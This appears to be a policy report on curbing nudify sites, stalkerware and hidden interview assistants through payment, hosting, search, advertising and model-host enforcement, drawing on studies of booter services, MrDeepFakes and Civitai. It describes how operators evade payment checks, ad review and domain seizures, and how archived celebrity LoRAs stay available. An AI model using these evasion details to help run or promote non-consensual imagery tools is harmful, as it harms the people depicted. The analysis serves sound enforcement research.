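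McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistent complaints. One software company complained about every seller it could find and then about each new account they opened, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost at once. Two sellers escaped by dropping that company's products while continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. The pharmacies faced less thorough complaints in a larger and more profitable market.

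In the study, trademark owners chose which accounts to report, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some sellers were also refusing suspected test purchases, so a failed purchase doesn't prove that real customers couldn't pay. The study ended in mid-2012, only months after most of the complaints, so it can't show how long the effect lasted.

Even so, the sellers lost customers by trying to avoid complaints. Some pharmacies began to demand identity documents or a prescription from new buyers, and one marketer who worked for them said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Others disguised the type of business or ran payments through unrelated firms. These tricks themselves broke the networks' rules, and many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out.

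The second trade sold denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. The services were called "booters" or "stressers", and a month's subscription typically cost less than $20. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 23 of them that accepted PayPal. Researchers recorded the services' payment accounts for about six weeks in spring 2014, then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them.

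PayPal accounts lasted about eight days on average before the reports and about three afterwards. The share of time in which PayPal payments were unavailable rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 services closed during the study, and most of the others turned to Bitcoin or similar methods. The study had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway, although several closed services blamed PayPal. Many services kept opening new PayPal accounts after losing the money in old ones, which suggests that Bitcoin did not work as well.

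A leaked database later showed that one seller's monthly revenue fell by about half after PayPal acted. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) analysed the records of the seller, vDOS, which earned more than $597,000 over two years and launched 915,000 attacks. Krebs on Security (2017) dates its peak to mid-2015. According to PYMNTS, its revenue had been rising and reached more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted, but fell to just over $20,000 by its last full month of business, about a year later.

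Losing PayPal therefore seems to have cost vDOS about half its income, which had not recovered by the end of the records. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, used the same database to follow individual customers and found that those who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. But vDOS kept operating despite the lost payments until hackers broke into it and police arrested the people running it.

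These figures don't measure displacement, the share of users who move to a substitute when a product is removed. A customer who wouldn't pay vDOS in Bitcoin might have bought the same attack from a rival that still took PayPal, so the number of attacks may have fallen by much less than half.

Nudify sites resemble the attack services more than the pharmacies. They are cheap, deliver at once and probably attract many impulse buyers, so an awkward payment step should deter a fair number of customers. But paying in cryptocurrency is easier now than in 2015, and a card button that hides the conversion removes most of the effort. Customers can also run image models on their own computers for free, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes. The loss of half of vDOS's income therefore looks like an upper estimate for nudify sites.

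### Stalkerware and hidden assistants

Payment companies have taken little public action against stalkerware. The monitoring app pcTattletale stayed in business until a hacker broke into it in May 2024, and apparently it could still take payments until then. TechCrunch has reported that the Vietnamese developers of another monitoring app, TheTruthSpy, used forged American identities to collect customers' payments, partly because PayPal's systems kept flagging them. This suggests that PayPal's checks hindered the sellers but didn't stop them.

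Stalkerware companies are probably more vulnerable to losing payment services than nudify sites are. A subscription can cost $100 a year, customers renew, and someone monitoring a partner probably wants a simple purchase. An investigator also has an easier complaint if a company disguises the charge, as pcTattletale's founder offered to do by billing spyware as a "generic computer scan". The bank can then close the company's account for misdescribing the sale, without deciding whether the app is mainly useful for spying.

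There is no public case of a payment company cutting off a hidden assistant. The closest precedent involves essay mills. In March 2019 Damian Hinds, then England's education secretary, called on PayPal to stop handling payments for them, and PayPal said it was already reviewing such companies. Six years later essay mills were still advertising openly in England, despite the 2022 ban.

Cluely would also be hard to remove under existing card network rules, because a customer who pays $20 a month for answers in a job interview is usually buying something legal, and the same subscription covers notes from business meetings. Mastercard could still decide that its own brand would suffer from association with a company that once promised help to "cheat on everything". Many people would object, even if they disliked the product.

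### Who decides what people may buy

The objection to cutting off payment is that a few private companies would decide which lawful goods people can buy, with no judge, published reasons or appeal. Video game stores faced this problem in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve then removed many adult games from its store, Steam, the largest for computer games, and banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks.

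About a week later itch.io, a store for independent games, hid all its adult titles from search and browsing, saying it had to act quickly to keep taking payments. Developers complained that games with little or no explicit content, including some about abuse and gay relationships, had disappeared along with the pornography. The store began restoring free titles after about a week, but charging for adult games remained difficult.

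None of the payment companies accepted responsibility. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that processors and their banks had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a network can write a vague rule that a bank reads broadly for fear of a fine. The processor then passes on the bank's reading, and the store removes more than anybody asked for.

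Ferguson and Meador recognise a version of this danger, arguing that processors would shut out legitimate businesses if they were liable for every dishonest seller regardless of what they knew. They had fraud in mind, but a small game store is in the same position as a risky start-up. The processor makes little profit on the store's account, and dropping the store is cheaper than checking its catalogue.

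Defenders of payment pressure reply that banks and processors already choose their customers, and that no one has a right to a card account. Both points are true, but they are a weak answer when two networks handle most card payments and a store can't realistically do without them. American politics has also turned against such refusals. Two weeks before the attorneys general wrote their letter, President Trump signed an order telling bank regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

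A better reply is to limit the pressure to products that a law prohibits. Steam's games were mostly legal and depicted invented characters. A nudify site undresses real people without their consent, and in England, Minnesota and the European Union it now breaks a law that elected legislators passed. A payment company that cuts off such a site is enforcing a public decision, and the operator can dispute the facts. The networks could make errors easier to correct by naming the law, telling the seller why it lost its account and offering an appeal to someone other than the bank that closed it.

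The same limit would protect general image editors, most of whose customers do nothing wrong. It would also let hidden assistants keep taking payments until a legislature banned them. That would harm the employers and examiners they deceive, but a rule based on what Mastercard finds embarrassing would cut off other products besides software for cheating in interviews.

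## Cutting off hosting, advertising and search

A nudify site that loses its card processing can switch to cryptocurrency, but it can't operate without a server, a web address and some way for customers to find it. Other companies supply all of these, and some refusals would hurt the operator much more than others. Losing the host takes the site offline at once, while losing an advertising account only means new customers arrive more slowly. How long the damage lasts matters as much as its size. An operator can replace a host within hours but may need much longer to regain a good place in search results.

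### Hosts, web addresses and sign-in buttons

A web host runs the computers that store a site's pages. Many operators also use a content delivery network, whose servers sit between visitors and the host. The network makes the site load faster, absorbs attacks and hides which company hosts it. A registrar sells the domain name, the address that visitors type.

A few companies served most of the 181 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed. Cloudflare, a content delivery network, served 104 of them, about 58%, and Vercel, which hosts web pages, served another 28. Namecheap had registered 65 of the domain names. The institute had no reason to think that these companies knew what the sites did. Indicator's earlier *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites, about 73%, which is almost the same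 share as Cloudflare and Vercel have in the newer list.

If Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites at once, they would be easier to attack, and anyone could see which companies hosted them and complain to those companies. Few of the sites would stay offline for long, because most use common software that an operator can quickly install with another provider. The institute concludes that a lasting effect would require several providers to act together.

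A provider's records may be more useful than its refusal of service. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2018 police arrested a man who sold denial-of-service attacks, after an investigation that began with his Cloudflare account. Records could also show which sites have the same operator. Four-fifths of the nudify sites hide their owner's name in the public register, but the institute found many domains that shared an icon, a support email or a server address, including ten on a single Vercel address. There are therefore fewer operators than sites, and a provider that closes one domain may still serve the same customer's others.

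Losing the domain name hurts the operator more than losing the host, because bookmarks and old links stop working. A new name costs a few dollars, but the operator has to tell customers about it. Many can do so through Telegram, where most of the 28 sites the institute examined closely had a channel, bot or affiliate group.

Cutting off sign-in services matters less, because operators can easily replace them. Google's sign-in button appeared on 53 of the 85 sites in Indicator's count. Without it, some customers would lose access to credits they had bought until the operator added another way to log in. But developers have to register with Google to use the button, so Google can find these sites without waiting for complaints.

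Hosting matters more to a stalkerware company, whose product is largely the messages and screenshots on its server, than to a nudify site. An operator can rebuild a nudify site from a copy of its code, but a stalkerware company locked out of its server may lose everything its customers paid to see. The founder of pcTattletale gave up after Amazon locked his account, though by then a hacker had already published the company's data.

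### The end of MrDeepFakes

A provider's refusal of service can close a site for good, as happened with MrDeepFakes. The site opened in 2018 and let users upload and watch deepfake pornography and trade custom videos on its forums, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. In early May 2025 its operators replaced the homepage with a notice that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently". They added that lost data made it impossible to continue and that they would not relaunch, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

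The site's operators didn't name the provider, and nobody has established why it withdrew. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, which may have worried the provider. The loss of data probably forced the site to close, since with good backups it could have moved to another host.

MrDeepFakes had grown out of Reddit's February 2018 ban on a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, many of whom moved to the site, according to Ding and colleagues.

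In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened on 4chan and two pornography sites after MrDeepFakes closed. They left the two pornography sites unnamed to avoid advertising them. On each site, they combined other categories of pornography into a mix that had followed the same trend as the deepfake category before the House vote, and used it to estimate how many deepfake posts would have appeared without the vote and the closure.

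All three sites had more activity than expected over the following 23 weeks. On one unnamed site, the deepfake section averaged 737 extra posts and 111 extra new contributors a week. On the other unnamed site, the AI-generated category averaged about 103 extra posts a week, while the categories for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. The 4chan board for adult requests averaged about 3,300 extra posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for a fake sexual image, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, classmates and colleagues.

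Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this as displacement, but much of the growth seems to have had another cause. MrDeepFakes had collected about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The increase on the first unnamed site alone was more than five times that, and it began in March, before the vote and the closure. Image generators were also improving and spreading during 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts but not posts of the other kinds of pornography used for comparison. The estimate for 4chan is less reliable because an eleven-day outage there ended just before the vote.

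The study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the Act, or show whether any of the new contributors came from MrDeepFakes. But it is good evidence that closing the best-known site, with a federal law on the way, didn't reduce activity on the others.

### Where a nudify site's visitors come from

Using SimilarWeb data, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that the ten largest nudify sites had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

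| How visitors arrived | Visits (millions) | Share | Whose refusal would affect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 | 52.5% | Registrar or host |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% | Those websites, and search engines that list them |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% | Social media companies |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 | 2.7% | Advertising platforms |

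A visit counts as direct when SimilarWeb can't detect a link that led to it. Some of these visitors typed the address or used a bookmark, and others probably tapped a link in a messaging app. Either way, they already had the address, so more than half the visits would continue even if every search engine and advertising platform refused to deal with the sites.

Search still matters more than its 25% share suggests. A man who finds a site through Google, bookmarks it and returns three times produces one visit from search and three direct visits, though search led to all four. But some people search by name for a site they already know, and the data don't separate these searches from general ones such as "undress app".

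If search engines refused to list these sites, that would probably hurt them more in the long run than any other single measure. An operator can buy hosting or a domain name from dozens of companies, but there are few search engines, and most people use Google. The effect would be much stronger if the site lost its domain name at the same time, because its regular customers would find a dead link and could not find the new address by searching.

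### Advertising

Display advertisements account for so little of the traffic that banning them completely would barely affect the ten largest sites. They matter more to new, unknown sites and to old ones returning under new names.

According to Indicator, CrushAI, a group of nudify apps and websites, placed thousands of advertisements on Meta's services, including Facebook and Instagram, over about a year. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) explains that Joy Timeline had repeatedly evaded ad review after Meta removed its advertisements. Meta is seeking only to stop the company from advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, so a complete win would not shut down the apps.

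According to Meta, some of these advertisers avoid detection by using harmless pictures that a nudity filter won't catch, and others register a new domain as soon as Meta blocks the old one. Meta said it had built software to recognise the advertisements even without nudity and had broken up four networks of accounts since the start of the year. It had also passed more than 3,800 web addresses to other technology companies since late March. This may be more useful than the lawsuit, because those companies can block the same sites.

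Advertisements kept appearing after the suit. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that advertisers had posted identical advertisements for a nudify tool more than 600 times between April and July 2025, and that some had run for months. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools on Meta's platforms from 10 September 2025 onwards, and more than 25,000 over the year. Visits to the ten leading sites that Indicator tracks rose by 4% in the six months to October. These counts don't show how many advertisements Meta stopped, but they show that persistent sellers can get through. Meta also earns money from each advertisement it fails to catch.

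Promotion outside paid advertising is at least as important. YouTube sent 1.8 million visits to the ten largest sites in three months, more than any other social network, partly through videos that offered discount codes. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times, many of them in identical words. The institute also found sites that pay affiliates for each customer they bring. One site claims to have paid its affiliates more than $2.6 million in commissions of up to 40%. If that is true, they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

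Google's rules cover more of the product families in this report than Meta's statement does. Google's *Update to Enabling Dishonest Behavior policy (August 2020)* banned advertisements for products marketed "with the express purpose of tracking or monitoring another person" without authorisation. Its examples included hidden GPS trackers and spyware for reading a partner's texts.

Google's rule judged a product's purpose by its marketing. As with other tests of this kind, a seller could drop the slogan and go on selling the same product. Gizmodo's *Google takes aim at stalkerware and misses* pointed to a boom in products for catching unfaithful partners. According to All Global News' *Google Removes Stalkerware Ads*, TechCrunch found five stalkerware makers still advertising on Google a year later, and Google removed their advertisements after the report.

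Google's current *Enabling dishonest behavior* policy applies to products that "enable" unauthorised monitoring, whatever their advertising says. It also forbids advertisements for invented reviews and for services that enable academic dishonesty, such as essay generators. A hidden assistant sold for exams would clearly break this rule. One sold for job interviews could come under the wider ban on helping users mislead others, which PPC Land's *Google reorganizes dishonest behavior policy without enforcement changes* describes as one of three categories. Losing access to Google's advertising would do little harm to a company like Cluely, which attracted customers with provocative videos that people shared for free.

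### Search results

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify apps" and "AI clothes remover apps". All three returned links to nudify tools on the first page. Articles recommending the "best" tools ranked near the top, some of them on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Removing these articles from search results would also reduce visits through links on other websites, which make up 16% of the total.

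When the institute asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, all of them refused, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Google and Microsoft have therefore already decided that they shouldn't recommend these tools, but their search engines still do. Search engines also have to sort harder cases, such as news reports about the tools, advice for victims and general photo editors, but a site that advertises undressing women is easy to classify.

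Authorities have started to press search engines to act. Ding and colleagues note that the National Association of Attorneys General wrote to search engines and payment companies, and UK law requires search services to reduce the risk that users find illegal content. Removal has a precedent in the trade in denial-of-service attacks, where Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024. Vu and colleagues report that sellers of these attacks have since almost disappeared from search results, and that the first few pages are now mostly news and legal information.

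The agency had also bought search advertisements warning people that the attacks were illegal. The campaign ran from December 2017 to June 2018 and cost a few thousand pounds. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements did. A similar warning could reach a teenager who searches for an undressing app and may not know that using one is a crime.

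### What police seizures did to another market

Nobody has yet measured what happens to nudify users when a site closes. Police seizures of sites that sell denial-of-service attacks offer the best evidence, though from a different market. Vu and colleagues could count visitors because they ran the warning page to which police redirected the seized addresses, and they could count attacks because they had records from decoy servers that detect them.

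In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 sites, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a slightly different address. The other 23 never returned. In May 2023 police seized the domains of 11 sites, nine of which had been targeted in the first round, and all 11 were back within days.

After the first round of seizures, sites that returned at new addresses had 80–90% less traffic than before, even though many had announced the change on Telegram. This suggests that losing a domain name can do lasting damage to a site that depends on direct visits, as the largest nudify sites do. But the warning page recorded only people who visited seized addresses, so it couldn't show how many of them went to sites the police had not seized.

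Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first round and recovered in about six weeks. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The second round had no clear effect. Small new sites seem to have replaced the old ones, so customers could still buy attacks even though the sites they had used were nearly empty.

Some operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one of 15 sites that the FBI seized in December 2018. Its owner had registered a spare domain six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, the new address was among the million most visited in the world, and customers could still log in with their old passwords.

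Police have continued to seize these sites while also pursuing their customers. In April 2026 they took down 53 more domains and gained access to data on more than three million user accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Operation PowerOFF*). They have since warned users directly, bought search advertisements aimed at young people and had more than 100 addresses removed from search results (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*). Warnings could reduce demand, which seizures alone did not do for long.

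### How much one closure removes

The effect of closing a nudify site depends on how many of its visitors move to other nudify sites. The largest site has about 9 million of the roughly 40 million monthly visitors. If it closed and 60% of its visitors moved to other sites, 3.6 million people would stop, and the total would fall by 9%, from 40 million to 36.4 million.

The total falls by the site's market share multiplied by the share of its users who don't move. Here that is 22.5% times 40%, or 9%. The example assumes that 60% move, and no study supplies the real figure. If only 20% moved, the total would fall by 18%, and if 90% moved, it would fall by about 2%.

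The calculation also assumes that each visitor uses only one site. If 3 million of the 9 million also used another site, closing the largest would reduce the sites' combined visitor count by 3 million without stopping any of those people. Displacement can also change over time, as it seems to have after the 2022 seizures, when new sellers took a few weeks to appear. It should be lower when many sites close at once, because users have fewer places to go.

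Anyone planning to cut off a nudify site could find the real figure by recording the following for several months before and after:

- weekly visitors to the site, and to a list of its competitors fixed in advance
- new domains that share the operator's icon, support email, server address or Telegram channel
- how visitors reach the replacement sites, especially whether they come from search or from messaging apps
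- use of substitutes that web traffic data miss, such as Telegram bots and downloads from model-hosting sites
- requests for fake nudes on public forums, and reports from victims, schools and helplines
- changes in the law, new image generators and school holidays, any of which could alter the numbers

Of these, reports from victims measure the harm most directly, but they are slow and incomplete, and publicity about a closure may increase their number. If the police or a registrar take over the domain, they can redirect it to a warning page that counts returning visitors, as they did with the seized attack sites. The page should keep only the information about visitors that the count requires.

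## Dealing with open-source copies

Losing a host or a card processor can put a company out of business, but a free copy has no company behind it. Once people have downloaded the code or the model, they can run it on their own computers, and no bank, host or regulator can switch it off. If most customers would move to a copy, closing the sellers would achieve little. How many would move depends on how much trouble a copy is to use and what it still needs from other people.

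### DeepNude

In June 2019 a small team began selling DeepNude, a program for Windows and Linux that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The free version covered the picture with a large watermark, and the paid one cost $50. Its makers withdrew the program a day after Vice reported on it, writing that "the world is not yet ready for DeepNude". They also predicted that people would share copies. According to Ding and colleagues, the app had more than 95,000 active users.

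The program ran on the customer's own computer, so the withdrawal ended sales but didn't affect anyone who already had it. Within days people were passing it around on forums and Telegram. Programmers also figured out how it worked and posted a rebuilt version on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitHub took that version down in July. The makers then sold the business to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

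In 2020 the security firm Sensity found a Telegram bot that seemed to run on a version of DeepNude. Its users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. They only had to send a photo, because the bot's operator had already installed the software. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 nudify programs built on DeepNude and on free face-swapping code. Most of the damage from DeepNude's copies probably came through services like these, which have operators and hosts and often take payments.

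### Free hidden assistants

Cluely launched in April 2025 and had free rivals by early July at the latest. That month a start-up called Pickle released Glass, an open-source assistant that follows a meeting and doesn't appear in screen recordings. The developer of an earlier free assistant complained that Pickle had used his code without respecting its licence, and Pickle then credited him and changed the licence. It is hard to establish exactly when the first free rival appeared, because anyone can post code without announcing it and later rename or delete it.

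Developers wrote these assistants from scratch or from each other's code, without needing anything from Cluely. The software is fairly simple, and much of Cluely's advantage came from its marketing.

A free assistant still needs an AI model to write the answers. Users typically connect their own account with a company such as Google or OpenAI. The company could refuse to help, but a coding question from an interview looks the same as one from a student practising at home. Users can also run an open-weight model on a good laptop, though it may answer more slowly.

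There are no published figures on how many people use free assistants. The first customers for this kind of product were software engineers, who install code from GitHub as part of their jobs, so free versions probably attract a larger share of assistant users than of nudify tool users.

### Open-weight image models

People make most free nudify tools today by adapting a general open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion (released in 2022) or Flux (released in August 2024), rather than by copying a product. Sometimes they add a LoRA, a small add-on to the model, trained on images of a particular person. The model's developer can't prevent this, because people adapt the model on their own computers and can delete any filter.

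In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that Civitai, the most popular site for sharing such models, hosted 34,439 tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRAs, which can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes to make on a powerful home computer. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of the celebrity models in December 2024 alone.

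Among the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man. Uploaders used the "Celebrity" tag loosely, in one case for a model depicting an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

For ethical reasons the researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they couldn't tell how many people used the models for sexual images. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai's rules at the time banned showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context" but did not clearly ban models of real people. An uploader could comply by illustrating the model with pictures of the person clothed.

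A small group did much of the uploading. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model, about half had uploaded just one, and a single user had uploaded 975.

### Who uses the copies

The best evidence comes from forums where people make and request sexual fakes. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) collected 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan community and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to AI pornography, all dated 9 June to 21 November 2025. The researchers labelled several hundred by hand and trained software to label the rest of the 4chan material. The software spotted mentions of tools well but was weaker at judging what a poster was doing. It mostly erred by missing cases, so the counts are probably too low.

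The two sites had different specialities. On 4chan, people exchanged models, LoRAs and instructions for making pictures at home, and three-quarters of the requests for resources were for these tools. Guides linked from the threads led to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities. About 90% of the reactions to shared LoRAs were positive, but 30% of the reactions to links to paid nudify apps were negative.

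On Reddit, people promoted the paid apps. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned at least one of 54 such apps, and two-thirds of the users who mentioned an app also shared a referral link, which can earn them free credits. The nude-generating model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. The researchers conclude that technical users share models while beginners go to paid apps. They didn't measure anyone's skill, but the large contrast between the sites makes this plausible.

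Only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image on 4chan (0.4%) received one in reply, by the researchers' count. People who wanted a fake therefore had a reason to pay for an app or learn to make their own.

Posts that taught others made up only 1.3% of the comments, but they may have had a large effect. Of the 391 people who posted under a name, 71 took part in other ways before they began sharing fakes, and 40 of those 71 (56.3%) had already interacted with someone who taught. This is an association in a small group, and people who had decided to make fakes would naturally seek out teachers. The researchers also don't report how many users talked to a teacher and never made anything. Named users may be unusual too, since more than 95% of the posts were anonymous.

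Mentions of the leading app on Reddit fell sharply after new terms of service in October 2025 let its operator cancel reward credits. Many of the later mentions were complaints from users who had lost their credits, some of whom moved to other apps. No regulator seems to have forced the change, but the drop in mentions suggests that much of the promotion depended on rewards. If so, getting operators to end their referral schemes could reduce promotion more than deleting posts one at a time.

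Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 4chan's board for adult requests over 41 days from late January 2026. They identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos. Non-celebrities were the subjects of roughly 56% of the fakes and 75% of the 16,876 requests. AI-detection software attributed 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. The image figure excludes photographs in which only the clothes had changed, because the software couldn't reliably identify their source.

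These shares don't measure how many people ran a model at home. Paid nudify sites use the same open-weight models, so the software could fail to distinguish a picture made on a website from one made at home.

Cui and colleagues also found that 61 named users, who had each posted at least five fakes, produced about a fifth of the total. The busiest posted 780. Some of the 61 used their free pictures to advertise paid commissions, and 17 gave technical advice. Some would accept only private individuals as targets, or asked requesters to name the woman and explain how they knew her.

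About 23% of requests on this board got a picture. The rate is much higher than the one Medeiros and colleagues found, partly because the board exists for requests and partly because Cui and colleagues matched faces across a whole thread instead of counting direct replies. Someone who could never set up a model can still get a picture made with one if someone on the board chooses to make it.

### Civitai's ban on real people

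Civitai is the best test so far of what happens when the main source of copies changes its rules. Under pressure from payment companies, it tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025. Its card processor stopped serving it in May anyway, and it turned to cryptocurrency, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite as an example of how sites adapt to payment restrictions. It also banned models of real people that month.

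In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured what happened after Civitai introduced new rules on 23 April. They collected 23,947 listings from eight model-sharing sites, advertised for purposes that at least one of the sites restricts. About three-quarters were for sexual content. The day after the new rules, a huge batch of Civitai's models appeared on an archive site that keeps records and download links for models from elsewhere. The archive had 62% of all the listings created on the eight sites that month, and 79% of those were created on that day.

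The one-day jump, which Wang and colleagues call a migration, looks more like somebody copying Civitai's catalogue in bulk than thousands of developers deciding to move, because every model they found on the archive came from another site. Either way, the archive still listed 997 models that Civitai had removed.

New uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These totals are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people, because only 935 of the 23,947 listings depicted them and the ban did not cover most of the others.

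Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban pushed people there. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they have no earlier level to compare with. A more informative comment came from a user who wrote that people had been making new celebrity LoRAs privately since the ban, and that he couldn't find the ones he wanted for two women. For him, at least, the ban had made it harder to get a particular model.

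Early in 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 4,216 working links to models that 4chan users had shared, of which 1,451 were explicitly for sexual images. Nearly all of those 1,451 came through one archive, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original site at least once. More than half were LoRAs of a specific person, covering 492 celebrities. Civitai's ban ended easy access on the most popular site but left many old models available to people who knew where to look. No one has yet counted downloads or the fakes people made before and after the ban, so its full effect can't be judged.

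### What a copy does to each lever

A free copy weakens every enforcement method, though some more than others. The table covers the case where the original seller is gone and some people still have the code or model.

| Lever | What a free copy takes away | What survives, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | A seller with advertising, customers and income to use as evidence | Charges against people who use the copy to spy, or who sell pictures made with it |
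| Regulator's order | Control of the product, since the order binds a company that no longer runs it | Deletion of the company's data, and the ban on its owner returning to the trade |
| Civil suit | A defendant with money | Suits against identifiable users, and against anyone who offers the copy as a service |
| Tool ban | Much of its reach over private use at home | The ban on hosted services, which applies wherever the operator got the code |
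| App store removal | The need for a store listing on a computer | A real obstacle on phones, especially iPhones, where installing outside the store is difficult |
| Payment refusal | Any payment for the tool itself | Pressure on commissions, paid hosting and training services |
| Hosting refusal | The need for a host after the download | Pressure on the sites that supply the download, since new users must get it somewhere |

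Open-source copies weaken payment restrictions more than other controls, but people often still pay for services related to the copies. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 models linked to a commission service that listed 914 completed orders. Two companies that run image models for paying customers offered 3,930 of the listed models, so a customer could use one without downloading anything. A payment firm or regulator can put pressure on both kinds of business.

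Open-source copies matter least for stalkerware, because it needs a server to receive the phone's messages. Free programs for controlling someone else's phone exist, but a jealous husband who uses one has to set up that server and keep it running.

### What code and model hosts forbid

GitHub removed the DeepNude copy in 2019 under a general rule against sexually obscene content. Since 2024 it has also banned projects that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or that encourage people to make them. The ban depends on a project's purpose, so general image software can stay. GitHub mostly responds to reports, and WIRED found in January 2025 that more than a dozen projects linked to deepfake pornography had avoided enforcement. GitHub seems to have no rule aimed at hidden assistants.

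Enforcing the rule more strictly on GitHub would have a limited effect, because GitHub mostly hosts programs that run models. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used at least one of the models on their list. Of the projects they could classify, most were general tools for generating images, and only six were model stores. They judged 15 to be designed for harmful services, some of which involved fictional characters.

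Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, has stricter written rules. It bans content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and sexual content created without their consent. But Hawkins and colleagues found 197 Stable Diffusion and Flux models of real people there, none with any sign of consent. Civitai, whose rules at the time had a gap that allowed such models, had 1,884 in the same sample. The sites attract different users, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

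Hugging Face also stores many of the backup copies that the archive links to. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 backup files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Most of the collections had no description, which makes them hard for the public to find and report. Hugging Face should be able to find them fairly easily by following the archive's links. Removing them would not empty the archive, because only a quarter of its listings had a backup on Hugging Face.

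The tools Hugging Face hosts are another weak point. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than those nine. Hugging Face could add a filter to tools that run on its own computers, where users can't delete it.

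A rule shared by model hosts would work better than separate ones. If Civitai passed on the digital fingerprint of every model it removed, as Wang and colleagues recommend, other sites could block the identical file. An uploader could avoid an exact match by changing the file slightly, but the bulk archives hold thousands of unaltered files that would be easy to match.

### Can publishing code be an offence?

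The law in England and Wales can reach open-source copies. The 2026 ban applies to anyone who makes or supplies a nudify tool, so distributing one for free doesn't appear to avoid it. Under the ban's reasonable-person test, a LoRA of a named actress, tagged for nudity, would be hard to defend. Stable Diffusion should fall outside the ban unless its publisher promoted it for undressing people.

The European Union's position is less clear. The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from its bans on practices such as nudification. Under the Act, a system is put on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, though it can be free of charge. A company that gives away an image generator to attract business could therefore be covered, but a hobbyist who uploads a LoRA probably isn't, and a LoRA may not count as an "AI system"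 at all.

The EU's requirement of adequate safeguards is also awkward for open-weight models, because users can remove filters. Developers can remove sexual pictures from the training data before release, but others can restore the model's ability to make them. Wan's developers said they had filtered their data, but most of the videos that Cui and colleagues found were still made with Wan.

Minnesota's ban targets people who own or control a nudification service. Someone who uploads code but never runs it for others may not control a service in that sense. A developer could also cite the exemption for tools that require technical skill, though the statute refers to skill in controlling the picture, not in installing a program.

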